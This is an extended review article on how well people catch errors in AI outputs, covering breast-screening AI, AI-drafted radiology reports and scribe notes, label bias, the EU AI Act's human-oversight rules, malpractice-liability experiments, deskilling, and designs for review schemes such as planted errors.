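Some radiologists reply that the few cancers an AI misses may be the dangerous ones. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added AI to double reading for 15,356 German women. Of the 115 cancers, the AI alone found ten. Nine of these were invasive, all of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers, four of which were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The team concluded that human readers remain essential.

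That conclusion is less decisive than it sounds. The average radiologist in the study missed about 27 of the 115 cancers. Of the 12 triple-negative cancers, the average radiologist found ten and the AI found eight, a difference that could easily be chance. One radiologist plus the AI would have found 111 of the cancers, and two radiologists found 105. These results are a good argument for keeping one person reading every image, but not for keeping two.

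Another objection concerns false alarms. In Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader*, Shama Puri, a British radiologist, and colleagues warn that an AI reading alone would send too many women to assessment clinics. That is a reason not to let AI recall women by itself, but it has little bearing on whether AI should be allowed to clear them. The wishes of women and readers matter too, and De Vries and colleagues designed the Aberdeen study around them, using AI to support rather than replace human decisions.

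A stronger reason for keeping people involved is that an AI's performance can change without warning. Warren and colleagues cite a case in which a software upgrade to X-ray machines altered an AI's results, and the companion British study had to reset the AI's threshold when it ran at 12 sites. If nobody reads the cases an AI clears, a programme may not learn that it has begun missing cancers until interval cancers appear years later.

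Having people read a random sample of cleared cases would be of limited help. In PRAIM's comparison group, readers found one cancer for about every 4,300 examinations that the AI considered normal, so a sample of 10,000 would contain two or three detectable cancers. Monitoring the share of cases that the AI flags would reveal some faults much sooner. In Aberdeen, the AI there flagged 14.6% of cases, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. But a stable share would not prove that the AI was still flagging the right women.

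*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes the next large trial, a British study of 700,000 women at 30 sites that tests AI as a replacement for the second reader. One person still looks at every mammogram, so the trial will not settle whether an AI can clear cases alone.

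## From images to drafted reports, text and code (2023 to 2026)

In breast screening, AI scores or marks images, but generative AI can write the whole report, which a radiologist then edits and signs. Doctors in other fields now edit AI drafts of consultation notes and replies to patients. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says clinicians are moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, and warns that people do not always review effectively or consistently.

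### Why omissions are a different problem

If a draft mentions a nodule in the left lung, the radiologist can check that lung and delete the sentence if no nodule is there. To find a nodule the draft leaves out, the radiologist has to search the scan as if there were no draft.

In radiology an omission often looks like a normal result. Many reports start from a template of normal sentences such as "No pericardial effusion", and if the AI misses an effusion, that sentence stays in place. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a chest CT experiment that used this kind of template. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, correct or not, so an invented finding stood out, while a missed one left an unhighlighted normal sentence that looked like the correct ones around it.

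Omissions are also common. AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in these notes.

It is less certain that omissions are harder to catch than false statements. *For the record*, Fox and colleagues' review of AI scribes and similar tools, suggests that they may be, because the reviewer must notice what is missing. But it also cites a 2025 experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors.

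In an older experiment, reported in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 clinicians each spent about eight hours labeling the medical terms in patients' notes. When software had filled in some labels beforehand, the clinicians still corrected wrong ones, but they accepted some labels on words that should not have had any, and they added fewer labels of their own. In exit surveys they described themselves as thorough and did not mention the change. This resembles satisfaction of search, with the AI supplying the first findings. This result and the planted-error result could both hold if people catch omissions reasonably well when they set out to look for errors, but not when they are mainly trying to finish a document.

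### Time saved and errors kept

Several groups have compared how long radiologists take with and without drafts. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues timed them during live work at a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which describes a model that drafts CT reports, uses times that the readers reported themselves.

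| | Material | Without a draft | With a draft | Accuracy of finished reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Plain X-rays, live work | 189 seconds | 160 seconds | No clear difference |
| Acosta and colleagues | Chest CT, simulated drafts | 573 seconds | 435 seconds | No clear difference |
| *NV-Reason-CT* | CT | 26 minutes | 13 minutes | Not tested |

A draft can save time by reducing dictation, which is harmless, or by leading the radiologist to examine the scan less, which may be harmful. These timings do not distinguish between the two. Drafts also do not always save time. One of the three readers in the experiment by Acosta and colleagues took slightly longer on average with them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians edited nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them, and that measured time savings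 were inconsistent.

The Chicago study is the most informative about ordinary practice. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using the AI's drafts with the same number that those radiologists had reported earlier without drafts. Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in accuracy or in the number of omissions. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports that used drafts and 16 of those that did not.

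This is reassuring about the average report, although radiologists could choose when to use a draft and may have preferred simpler films. It doesn't show much about whether they caught the AI's errors. The raters judged the finished reports, so they could not tell whether a radiologist had corrected a bad draft or started with a good one. Corrections after signing cover only the mistakes that somebody later noticed.

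In the same study, the AI drafted reports for 97,651 X-rays, 33 of which showed an unexpected pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) that was urgent enough for a radiologist to call the patient's doctors. The system that searched the drafts for such cases missed nine of the 33, or one emergency in about 11,000 drafts. In those nine, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists described eight of them as small or uncertain. The true number of missed emergencies could be higher, because the study counted only cases that a radiologist reported and so left out any that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

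For chest X-rays, the radiologists typically made about 31 changes for every 100 words the AI had written. Most of those changes could have been to wording, so the amount of editing is weak evidence of careful checking and a poor substitute for a catch rate.

### Errors planted in the drafts

Researchers can measure a catch rate only if they know which errors the drafts contain. Acosta and colleagues had GPT-4 draft reports for 20 chest CT scans from the original reports, and told it to insert one to three errors in half of the drafts. A radiologist and two trainees edited the drafts, and on other occasions reported the same scans starting from a normal template. An independent radiologist found about 8 clinically significant errors in the 30 reports that began as AI drafts, and 11 in the 29 that began from the template.

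The result rules out a disastrous rise in errors, but a study with three readers and 20 scans could easily miss a substantial one. The drafts were also probably better than a working AI would have produced, since they came from real reports. Acosta and colleagues counted the errors in the finished reports, not how many planted errors the readers removed, so the study doesn't provide a catch rate, though its design would have allowed one. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company co-founded by one of them, Pranav Rajpurkar. He and Eric Topol later argued for separating the roles of radiologists and AI.

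Drafts may help less experienced doctors more. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts of chest X-ray reports received higher quality scores than those who wrote their own (4.36 compared with 4.12). Their scores also varied less, which suggests that the drafts prevented some of the worst reports. An earlier version of the study, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), reports that at least three experts preferred the AI-assisted report in 52.7% of comparisons. A senior radiologist revised every report before the hospital issued it, and so could still catch errors that the juniors had accepted from the drafts.

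### First Read

The largest evaluation so far comes from a vendor, Aidoc, which in November 2026 released results for First Read, its AI for drafting reports on chest X-rays and CT scans. The announcement, published in Imaging Technology News as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), describes the study as preliminary. First Read was still investigational. According to Aidoc (2026), in June the US Food and Drug Administration gave the chest X-ray version "breakthrough" status, which speeds up the agency's review of a device but is not approval.

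Specialists rated reports on more than 20,000 scans, using a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which radiologists had used First Read.

| | Chest X-ray, without First Read | Chest X-ray, with First Read | CT, without First Read | CT, with First Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 4.8% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 2.4% |

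Aidoc describes the last row as a 31% reduction for chest X-rays and 45% for CT. That is 15 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 X-rays and 20 fewer per 1,000 CT scans. With so many scans, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But easier scans or better radiologists in the First Read group would produce the same pattern, so whether the comparison was fair depends on how the study assigned them.

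The reviewers could also see the reports they were rating, as in ordinary peer review, and such reviewers record far fewer disagreements than blinded re-readers do. The comparison can still be sound if they overlooked the same share of errors in both groups, but they may not have. An error that gets past both the AI and the radiologist is probably subtler than one that gets past the radiologist alone, so the reviewer is more likely to miss it too. This would make First Read look better than it is, but the effect would have to be large to explain the whole result. If reviewers caught half of the important errors in ordinary CT reports, they would have to catch only 27% of those in First Read reports for the two groups to be equally accurate.

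Even if First Read improves the average report, these figures do not show how well radiologists correct its mistakes.

### A second model as the checker

Software could also check the draft before a person reads it. Some systems look for errors in a report's text, such as a finding described as on the left in one paragraph and on the right in another. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), a specially trained model flagged possible errors, and two radiologists examined 50 of each type.

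| Type of error flagged | Both radiologists confirmed it | At least one confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 84% | 96% |
| Left and right confused | 60% | 76% |
| Change since the last scan | 30% | 92% |
| Wrongly used or missing "no" | 24% | 62% |

The radiologists disagreed on 31 of the 50 flags about changes since the last scan, so the software's reported precision depends heavily on which radiologist's judgment is used. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025), many false alarms arose because the model compared sentences word by word and ignored anatomical context. The developers added another pass in which the model checked each apparent contradiction against the full report. Checks like these help catch slips of wording, but they cannot find a tumour that the report never mentions, because leaving it out does not make the text inconsistent.

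A checker needs the source as well as the draft to find omissions. Fox and colleagues gave language models a transcript of a consultation and two versions of the note, one complete and one with an error, and had them score each version separately. The models gave the faulty note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs, depending on the instructions, when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50 to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would achieve 50%. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers did not produce a usable detector.

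The software did better when it worked from a list instead of the question "Is anything missing?" It first extracted the facts established in the transcript and then looked for each of them in the note. One version detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another detected 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the first version would find about 25 of them and raise 24 false alarms, and the second would find 37 and raise 56, so both would miss most of the notes with omissions. Both versions failed when the omitted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section left out a finding that the conclusion mentioned.

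A person could use the same method by listing what the source establishes before opening the draft. For a consultation, the list comes from the transcript, but for a scan, someone has to read the images to make it, which is the work the draft was meant to save. Checking a drafted radiology report for omissions is therefore hardly different from reading the scan independently.

Checkers have also reduced errors by AI agents, which take actions in a hospital's records instead of only drafting text. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on simulated tasks, such as recording whether somebody had told a patient's doctor about an urgent finding. The agents made a serious error in 19.4% of runs. Fixed rules lowered this to 16.7%, a change that could be due to chance, and adding a language model as a checker lowered it to 13.2%.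 About two-thirds of the actions the safeguards blocked would have done no harm. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human reviewer warned about these actions would stop the harmful ones or learn to ignore the warnings.

### Labels that favour the AI

Every catch rate depends on an answer key, and people increasingly use AI to help produce one. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) showed how much the key can matter. In the study, 51 high school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis, once with an AI and once without it, at least 28 days apart. With the AI, the students answered first and could then change their answers. The researchers scored them against the labels in a public collection of X-rays, and again against the judgments of a panel of one radiologist and two trainees who had seen neither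 the public labels nor the AI's answers.

The panel considered 23 of the 50 X-rays too doubtful to call either way. The table shows results for all 50 using the public labels, and for the other 27 using the panel's labels. The last row is calculated from the published rates at which students accepted and rejected the AI's wrong answers.

| | Public labels | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
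| Correct with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Wrong AI answers that students rejected | 48% | 65% |

The AI clearly improved students' accuracy when measured against the public labels, but the gain was half as large against the panel's labels and could have been due to chance in the main analysis. Most of the difference came from the doubtful X-rays, where seeing the AI's answer moved students towards the public label 116 times and away from it 26 times. The AI had learned from labels in the same collection, so it had presumably learned how borderline cases were labelled there and passed this on to the students. The gain against the public labels therefore doesn't establish that students became better at recognising arthritis.

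Baltay and colleagues do not claim that their panel was right. Its members agreed on the exact grade only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.18), and they tended to see more disease than whoever had labelled the collection. The catch rates in the last row also come from different sets of X-rays. But the same students, making the same decisions, appeared to catch either half or two-thirds of the AI's errors depending on which experts' grades counted as correct.

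The public labels were made before this AI existed. Labels that people make while seeing the AI's answers could distort the results more directly. Suppose an AI classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and experts then label the images while seeing its answers. They correct ten of its 20 errors and accept the other ten. The finished labels agree with the AI on 90 images, so its accuracy appears to be 90%. A perfect reader who never saw the AI's answers would also score 90%, because the labels are wrong on the ten images where the experts accepted the AI's errors. In a test of reviewers, anyone who caught one of those ten errors would appear to have raised a false alarm.

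The damage can grow if developers train the next model on these labels. Levy and colleagues warned of a feedback loop in which models learn from their own accepted mistakes and become more confident in them. Labels made without AI avoid this loop but can still be wrong. Fox and colleagues audited 98 consultation notes that clinicians had written for public research collections, and all 98 differed from the transcript in at least one way that mattered. Missing facts were the most common fault in the larger set.

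### Where the comparison with radiology holds

The experiments on drafts and labels all used medical material, so they do not measure how often reviewers catch errors in AI-written code, contracts or business summaries. But several of the conditions that cause trouble for radiologists also occur in that work.

Serious errors can be rare even when small ones are common, as in the Chicago drafts. A programmer who fixes the style of every function an AI writes may encounter a security flaw in only one in a thousand. If the prevalence effect carries over to text, that rarity would make the flaw easier to miss.

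Organisations also tend to introduce AI drafts because people are short of time. Aidoc's announcement cited research finding that the wait for outpatient scan results more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. AHRQ points out the irony that hospitals buy AI tools to save time, but clinicians may have to review the output less carefully to save it. An organisation that measures only how much faster its staff finish will not notice if they are faster because they check less.

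Reviewers can no longer rely on garbled wording to reveal errors, because a language model's errors read as smoothly as the rest of its text. *For the record* cites research on speech-recognition software in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a garbled word often looks wrong, and a doctor checking a dictated note knows what it was meant to contain. Fox and colleagues found that two of three commercial scribes had written up physical examinations for telephone consultations. Anyone who remembered the call could spot this, but the sentence itself would look normal to a colleague who read the note later. Levy and colleagues describe translators who adopted a machine's suggested phrasing even when it was not their usual style.

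### Where it breaks down

Text and code often allow checks that an image does not. A radiologist who doubts a shadow can look again or order another scan, but a programmer can run the code and see whether it gives the right answer, which can expose an error the programmer missed when reading it. Tests can also miss omissions. They cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so every test can pass even if an AI leaves out a safeguard that nobody listed.

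A reviewer can also trace a statement in a legal draft or a summary to its source. This works well against invented facts and citations, but less well when the source is misleading. In the simulation by Eminovic and colleagues, some records contained a plausible but wrong statement, such as an outside letter that named the wrong side of the body. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of those runs, whether or not they made an error, and 58% of their wrong statements cited it. A reviewer who followed the citation would have found a document that supported the error, and would have had to compare it with the others and judge which to believe.

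Radiologists are also usually specialists in the material they review, whereas people often ask an AI for help because they lack the expertise. The Hungarian students are an extreme example. By the public labels, the AI was right about 70% of the X-rays, while the students were right about 60% without it and 65% with it. They would have scored higher by accepting every answer the AI gave, although they would then have caught none of its errors. When someone in that position disagrees with the AI, they are usually the one who is wrong.

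Even specialists may be losing their advantage. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* includes a large study in which evaluators judged unedited AI reports on chest X-rays alongside radiologists' reports. They rated the AI's reports acceptable in 70.5% of evaluations and the radiologists' in 73.3%, and found missed abnormalities in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. AHRQ also raises the concern that people who rely on AI may lose some of their own skill, and that they remember less of a text they only read than of one they wrote. A doctor who edits a scribe's note may therefore be less able to notice what is missing than one who wrote the note from memory.

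The last difference is feedback. Cancer screening programmes eventually learn of many misses from interval cancers, and software faults sometimes appear within minutes. But a manager who reads an AI's summary of a long document may never open the document, and if the summary leaves out an important warning, the resulting decision will still look reasonable. A missing contract clause may cause no trouble unless a dispute arises, perhaps years later. In such work, a lack of complaints is not evidence that reviewers are catching the AI's errors.

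## What rules ask of reviewers, and how a review can be designed and tested (2024 to 2026)

When errors may never be discovered, an organisation can learn what share its reviewers catch only by measuring it. European law will soon require many organisations to assign people to oversee AI, but it does not specify what share of errors they must catch or require anyone to measure it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

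The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and medical devices. Article 14 deals with human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

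- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Organisations that use such systems have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

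Article 14 requires a second person only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although some police, border and asylum work is exempt. Because both people have to agree, the rule protects against wrong matches but also loses some correct ones.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The later date applies to radiology AI sold as a medical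 device. Cooley adds that a model on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly.

Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it requires only that developers enable people to remain aware of it. Awareness is hard to verify and may not help much. None of the experiments on AI advice compared reviewers who had been warned with reviewers who had not. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on developers and so does not properly address design and working context as causes of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when oversight is "effective". A hospital could document that it trained every radiologist in automation bias and still not know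 what share of the AI's errors they catch.

### Whether a person should answer for every output

Accountability is one argument for putting a responsible person behind every output. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that the expert should keep both the final decision and the responsibility for it, and cites a similar World Health Organization principle. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can demand an explanation from a doctor. The doctor may also know things the AI does not. In the large chest X-ray experiment, radiologists were more accurate when they had the patient's history, which the AI lacked, but the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

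In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues compare the doctor to a pilot who remains in command of a partly automated aircraft. They note that pilots may not use an automatic landing system outside its stated limits, such as a maximum crosswind. Language models have no comparable stated limits and can sound confident when they are wrong, so somebody has to judge when to stop relying on them.

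Critics doubt that making people responsible enables them to notice errors. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warned in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* against relying on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe. One reason, according to AHRQ, is that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI is rarely wrong.

Two commentaries broaden the criticism. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe a doctor who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst when an AI has flagged it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to needless treatment, but overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the AI was right. They object that this arrangement shifts responsibility for the AI's safety from developers to doctors. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*,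 call human oversight of medical AI more symbolic reassurance than real protection, partly because a lone reviewer is badly placed to detect harms to particular groups of patients.

The critics offer arguments rather than experiments, but the research on radiologists supports them on the narrow point. The Boston radiologists who missed 30% of added cancers believed they were reading for real patients and were fully responsible for the result. A signature on every output therefore establishes who must answer for an error, but it is weak evidence that anyone checked carefully for errors.

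W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would for now give clinicians narrow and clearly defined duties, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. Later, he would have regulators test whether an AI is safe with little supervision, and have experts audit random samples of its work. This could help hospitals that have no specialist to act as reviewer, but it depends on the tests being right, because fewer people could notice if they were wrong.

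### What a reviewer needs

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that sets four conditions for effective review. The reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. The AI Act covers most of these conditions, but neither Article 14 nor the duty to assign competent people mentions time, although the "support" required by that duty could be read to include it.

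Time is the easiest of the four to check. If 10,000 outputs arrive each month and a proper review takes six minutes, the work takes 1,000 hours a month, or six to seven full-time reviewers. An organisation that employs only two can spend less than two minutes on each output.

Reviewers mostly need to know where the system tends to fail. Nobody had warned the British readers in the CAD experiment that the software had missed most of the cancers in their test set. A published accuracy figure would not have helped them, because it measures average performance.

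Formal authority may have little effect if objecting is slow or unwelcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by 20 researchers, therefore also considers the reviewer's willingness to act and the effort and downsides of acting. It warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. It defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. By that definition, an organisation can't show that its oversight works by listing who approves what.

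### Blame for overruling the AI

Reviewers' willingness to object depends partly on what happens to them if they are wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a patient's brain bleed. The share of jurors who sided with the patient depended on what they learned about the AI.

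| What the jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about an AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and they heard how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

Jurors were much harsher when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI. They judged a radiologist who made the same mistake as the AI no more harshly than one who had worked without AI.

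The same team then tested whether reading the scan before seeing the AI's result affects how jurors assign blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second brain-bleed case, in which the AI was right and the radiologist overruled it. The radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result in one version, and both before and after in the other. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) blamed the radiologist who read once, and 74 of 140 (53%) blamed the one who read twice. The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI, although the two experiments used different jurors.

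Deciding before seeing the AI's answer has done little to help reviewers catch its errors, but these results suggest that it could make it safer for reviewers to overrule the AI. That might make them more willing to do so, but nobody has tested this. The practice may also take longer. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis, found that reading a CT scan first and then checking the software's marks added an average of 78 seconds per case, though the difference could be due to chance. AJMC (2026) also notes that the jurors never judged a double reading in which the AI had missed the abnormality.

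Following an AI's advice also seems to protect doctors who choose an unusual treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) told participants about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor gave either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one. An AI had advised one dose or the other. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. The table groups the results by the dose the patient received.

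| Dose given | AI's advice | 1,202 American adults | 248 German doctors | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Other dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article prints 6.07 as 60.07, evidently by mistake.) The rows in each pair describe the same treatment and harm, and differ only in the AI's advice. In both pairs, Americans rated the doctor about 0.4 points higher when the AI had agreed. The German doctors, who stand in for the experts German courts appoint, showed a clear difference only for the non-standard dose, and the German public only for the standard dose.

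None of these participants heard lawyers or discussed the case with other jurors, and most real malpractice claims settle out of court. In every scenario the patient had been harmed, so the experiments leave out the many occasions when a doctor rightly overrules an AI and the patient is fine. But most of the results suggest that a reviewer worried about being sued has a reason to agree with the AI, even when it has raised a false alarm. Telling jurors the AI's error rate reduced the blame, which gives hospitals a reason to measure and record that rate.

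### Whether reviewers keep their skill

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may become worse at the task without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

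The study only compared two periods, and the patients may have differed between them. A loss of six percentage points in three months would be alarming, but Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial planned in advance did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

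| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change from the first phase to the last in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval is compatible with a moderate loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so that group's result is less certain.

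The evidence on skill loss is therefore mixed, and it concerns doctors who search with AI, not people who review finished outputs. Ong and colleagues nevertheless recommend precautions borrowed from aviation, where European pilots must spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. They suggest that doctors could handle a minimum number of cases without AI, practise on simulated AI failures and occasionally have the software withdrawn without notice. They also worry that trainees may never acquire the skill, and suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they are competent without it. Nobody has shown that any of these measures preserves the ability to catch an AI's errors.

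### The steps of a review scheme

The research on radiologists suggests six steps for reviewing AI outputs. The table marks each step as tested (researchers have tried it on real or realistic work), inferred from related evidence, or untested. Nobody has tested all six together.

| Step | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which outputs need a person | Tested in breast screening, inferred elsewhere | Trials that reduced the number of human readers |
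| Send objections to a third person | Tested in breast screening, inferred elsewhere | English, Dutch and Swedish programmes |
| Plant known errors | Tested as a way to measure detection, untested as a way to improve review of AI | Boston mammograms and airport baggage |
| Hide the AI's answer on a sample | Blind re-reading tested on scans, inferred for AI drafts | Montreal head scans |
| Feed the results back | Inferred | Laboratory searches and breast screening test sets |
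| Watch patterns across many decisions | Inferred from calculation, untested in practice | Disagreement rates and AI flag rates |

Suppose that an organisation receives 10,000 AI outputs a month, that 200 are wrong, and that checking each one takes six minutes.

| | No review | 70% catch rate | 40% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 140 | 80 |
| Errors left | 200 | 60 | 120 |
| Share of released outputs that are wrong | 2.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
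| Hours of checking per error caught | – | 7 | 12.5 |

The lower catch rate leaves twice as many errors, but about 99% of released outputs are right in both cases. Someone who reads a few dozen of them would be unlikely to notice the difference.

### Choosing outputs and settling objections

If the organisation has too few reviewers to check everything properly, it can send them fewer outputs. Suppose 10,000 outputs contain 200 errors. Hurried reviewers can check all the outputs but catch only 40% of the errors, so 120 get through. Reviewers with enough time catch 70% of the errors in the outputs they check, but can check only 4,000. If the organisation picks 4,000 outputs that contain 180 of the errors, the reviewers catch 126 and 74 get through. If it picks at random, the 4,000 contain about 80 errors, so the reviewers catch about 56 and 144 get through. In this example, checking fewer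 outputs catches more errors than hurrying if the chosen outputs contain at least 115 of the 200 errors.

An AI's stated uncertainty could help decide which outputs a person reviews, but only if errors are more common where the AI reports more uncertainty. Breast screening programmes could check this against cancers that appeared later, but a company that has just bought a drafting tool usually has no comparable record of errors. The company should also send outputs to a person when an error would do serious harm, even if errors are rare.

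Reviewers will also object to some correct outputs. If they object to 2% of these, the rate at which Garland's readers called clear films abnormal, they will raise 196 mistaken objections a month, along with 140 valid ones at a 70% catch rate. If every mistaken objection turned a correct output into a wrong one, 256 errors would remain, compared with 200 without review. Few mistaken objections would do this, but the risk is a reason for somebody to examine each objection before anyone acts on it.

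An arbitrator who upheld 90% of the sound objections and 20% of the mistaken ones would reduce the 256 to about 113. The arbitrator would also dismiss 14 real errors, as screening panels dismissed some real cancers. An arbitrator with new evidence, such as the source document or a test run of the code, should make fewer such mistakes than one who only looks again at the same output.

### Planting known errors

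Airports have planted test targets in baggage screeners' real work since about 2000. Software known as threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they responded correctly. The airport can use the results to calculate each screener's detection rate, and screeners get more practice with rare targets, as in the laboratory remedy for the prevalence effect.

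In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although American airports were already using planted images. A checkpoint can therefore use planted images every day and remain vulnerable to threats that the images do not represent. The investigators tested the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so their results do not show that the images failed to improve X-ray screening. Security agencies keep most detection rates secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the images help.

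The Boston study of rare cancers used the same principle. An organisation could do the same with AI outputs by adding copies that contain known errors and removing them before they reach a customer or patient. It should tell reviewers that planted errors exist, but not where they are.

Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the catch rate. The table gives 95% confidence intervals. Its last column shows what the organisation could learn from a random 5% of its ordinary outputs, which would contain about ten real errors.

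| Share of errors caught | 50 planted errors | 200 planted errors | 10 real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56–81% | 63–76% | 40–89% |
| 40% | 28–54% | 33–47% | 17–69% |

Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 40%, and checking them takes five hours. But if reviewers catch 35 of the 50, they could be missing anywhere from 38 to 88 of the 200 real errors. With 200 planted errors, at the same catch rate, the range narrows to between 48 and 73, but checking takes 20 hours.

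Planting 200 errors also raises the share of outputs that are wrong from 2% to almost 4%. If the prevalence effect applies, reviewers will catch a larger share of errors than they would at the usual error rate. That helps while the planting continues, but the measured catch rate would then overstate how well reviewers do without it.

The larger danger is that planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. If reviewers caught 70% of planted errors but only 40% of the AI's own, an organisation relying on the test would believe that 60 of every 200 AI errors got through, when the true number was 120. Real errors from past months make better test material, but they include only those that somebody eventually noticed. The test set should include omissions as well as false statements.

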